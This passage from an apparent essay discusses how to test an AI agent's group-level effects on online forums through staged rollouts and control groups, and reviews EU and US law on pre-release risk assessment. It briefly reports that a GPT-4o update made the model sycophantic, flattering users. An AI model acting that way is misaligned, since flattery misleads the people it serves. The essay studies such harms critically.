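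The two-day rollout was also too fast to work as a test. OpenAI watched early usage closely, but only after the update had reached everyone. It could react within days because the fault was visible in single conversations. A change in how members of a forum treat each other would probably not have been visible that quickly. OpenAI's account covers individual users, so it provides no evidence about groups.

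OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The moderators' switch in the forum rollout serves a similar purpose. OpenAI also plans to let some users opt in to testing certain models early. That could produce useful complaints, but volunteers scattered across the world don't form the communities in which a group-level effect would appear.

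### What a careful rollout can still miss

Some effects appear only above a certain level of adoption. While most forums have no agent, growers who dislike it can move to another forum. Suppose each of the 20 treated forums loses five experts, who spread evenly over the 100 control forums. Each control forum gains one, so the trial shows a gap of six experts although each treated forum lost only five. After a full release, every forum would have the agent. Growers who dislike it might then put up with it or give up on forums, and the trial can't show how many would do each. The wider release to 200 forums helps only a little, because 90% of forums would still be without the agent.

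Other effects take longer to appear than any rollout schedule a company is likely to accept. A forum can rely on its existing experts for years while fewer newcomers learn enough to replace them. After the full release, the company can keep a few dozen forums without the agent, if they agree, and continue to compare them with the rest. This would detect slow harms, though late.

Other companies' agents may also arrive during the trial. Suppose either of two agents alone would lower civility by 6 points, and both together would lower it by 7. If the rival's agent joins every forum halfway through, the measured effect of the first agent shrinks from 6 points to 1. This happens because the rival's agent lowers civility on the control forums too, but it would look as if the harm were wearing off. Each company could truthfully report that its agent adds only 1 point to the harm done by the other,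 and both agents would stay within a 3-point limit. The company should record which agents are active on each forum, and should not count a forum with a rival's agent as agent-free.

Finally, the company may replace the model before the test is over. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a six-month stage could easily include two or three. The company could freeze the model on the trial forums, but then it would test a version that it no longer wants to release. If it lets the updates through, it tests its practice of updating the model. That may be closer to what members will experience, but the benefits of one update could offset the harm from another in the average results. Testing each change separately is not enough. OpenAI believes that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have made GPT-4o sycophantic. A reasonable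 compromise is to let small fixes through and repeat the full-activity stage on some forums after any update that changes the agent's tone or how often it posts.

### When a changed group is a harmed group

A rollout can establish that a forum has changed, but the company still has to decide whether the change is harmful, which can depend on the baseline. Suppose members answered 50% of newcomers' questions before the agent arrived. A year later, they answer 40% on forums with the agent and 35% on control forums, because many gardeners have moved to video sites. The forums with the agent are worse off than a year ago but better off than they would have been without it. The control forums show that the agent did not cause the decline, but they don't show whether 40% is enough for a forum to survive. A community that used to mock beginners might also not want to return to how it was.

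The agent may also change the standards by which members judge it. After a year, many members will never have known the forum without the agent, and the rest may have come to expect its style. The people who minded most may have left. Before the trial, the company should ask members which changes they would consider a loss. It should ask them the same questions afterwards, including those who have left. If the answers differ, it should report both sets, because the later answers draw on experience of the agent but may also have been influenced by it.

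Averages raise a further problem when a minority loses, because the data can't determine how much weight those losses should get. In Alibaba's trial, ratings rose by 0.09 points in one group of chats and fell by 0.41 in another, and the first group was about 16 times as large. If gains and losses count equally, customers gained overall. The losses would have to count about 3.6 times as much as the gains to reverse that result.

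A company can avoid choosing a weight by setting a floor, so that no subgroup named in advance may lose more than a fixed amount, however much the others gain. A floor makes most sense for losses that people can't easily avoid or make up for, such as when a forum member no longer gets any answers and so loses the main reason to be there. It makes less sense for a drop in chat ratings, because a customer who gives a lower rating may still have had the problem solved. If every small subgroup had a strict floor, chance results could block almost any release, so the company should set floors for only a few subgroups.

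### Who should decide

Members have the strongest claim to judge changes that affect only their forum. They know what it is for, and members of different forums can reasonably want opposite things. Experts who value blunt corrections may dislike a rise in politeness that beginners might welcome. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, similarly says that no single default could capture the preferences of the company's 500 million weekly users. But as with consent to a trial, a majority can outvote the people with the most to lose, and future members have no vote. Members may also enjoy a change that harms outsiders, such as growing hostility towards another community.

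Outside standards can protect people whom a vote would miss. A rule against shutting out disabled members, for example, should not depend on how popular they are. Common standards also stop a company from choosing its limits after seeing the results. But general standards leave much to interpretation, and precise ones may not fit a given community. Under a fixed minimum for civility, the blunt experts would count as a problem to correct.

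The developer is well placed to decide whether to stop a release because it has the data, can act within hours and will have to answer for the result. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. A company that must wait for a vote or a regulator before it withdraws a harmful agent will act too late. But the developer also earns money from the release, and OpenAI used its discretion to launch the update despite its testers' doubts.

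These arguments support giving the developer and the members different powers. The developer should be free to stop a release on suspicion, but not to continue one against the members' wishes. Members should decide whether they want a change, subject to outside limits that protect minorities and people beyond the forum. This arrangement would delay some useful agents, which would harm newcomers whose questions go unanswered in the meantime.

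### What the law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the clearest legal duty to assess such effects before release. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets the threshold for "very large" at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The forum company, with a million members, is far below that. If the company put its agent on forums hosted by a very large platform, the duty could fall on the platform.

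The risks listed in the Digital Services Act include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Polarisation could fall under civic discourse, and some kinds of exclusion under non-discrimination. The list has no obvious place for a harm such as members of a gardening forum no longer answering each other. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the list broad and ambiguous, so what it covers depends heavily on how platforms and regulators interpret it.

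Platforms must also reduce the risks they find, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data, which could help outsiders look for group-level effects. But these articles do not require a control group or any particular measure, so a platform might try to meet the duty with a written analysis, without running a trial.

A current case tests the duty to assess risks before deployment. X has built the chatbot Grok into its platform, where it can add context to users' posts, among other things (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In this respect it resembles the forum agent. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks, including in a report before deployment (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the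 Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and argues that platforms should not be able to choose which integrated services to leave out. The case mainly concerns sexualised images of real people, including children, so even a ruling against X might settle little about norms or polarisation.

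A second case better illustrates the difference between single responses and their combined effect. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act because its feed can draw users into repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding concerns how the recommendation system may create or worsen these risks. Checking one video at a time could miss this harm, though it is still a harm to individual viewers rather than a change in how they treat each other.

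The EU also has a code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, which its chairs describe as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), includes many parts of a good rollout. Developers who sign it may proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. They must also monitor it after release, including inside their own products. The code's examples of suitable methods include gradually expanding access, consulting communities and talking regularly with the people affected.

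The code covers risks to "society as a whole", but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A much weaker model could also discourage growers by answering first, as the agent in the invented forum does. The code applies to model developers, not to companies that build agents on somebody else's model. Developers must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, but the definition of manipulation covers strategic attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour, not the side effects of a helpful agent. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse most evaluations. About a third of the eventual change in the forum would have appeared within 20 business days.

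California's SB 53 does not cover these effects. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Norm drift does not come from a single incident and usually injures nobody. The law requires developers to state a model's intended uses when they release it, but not to test how those uses affect a community.

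New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The reporting duty is unlikely to cover a gradual harm, such as forum members slowly ceasing to answer each other, because there is no moment at which the 72 hours would begin.
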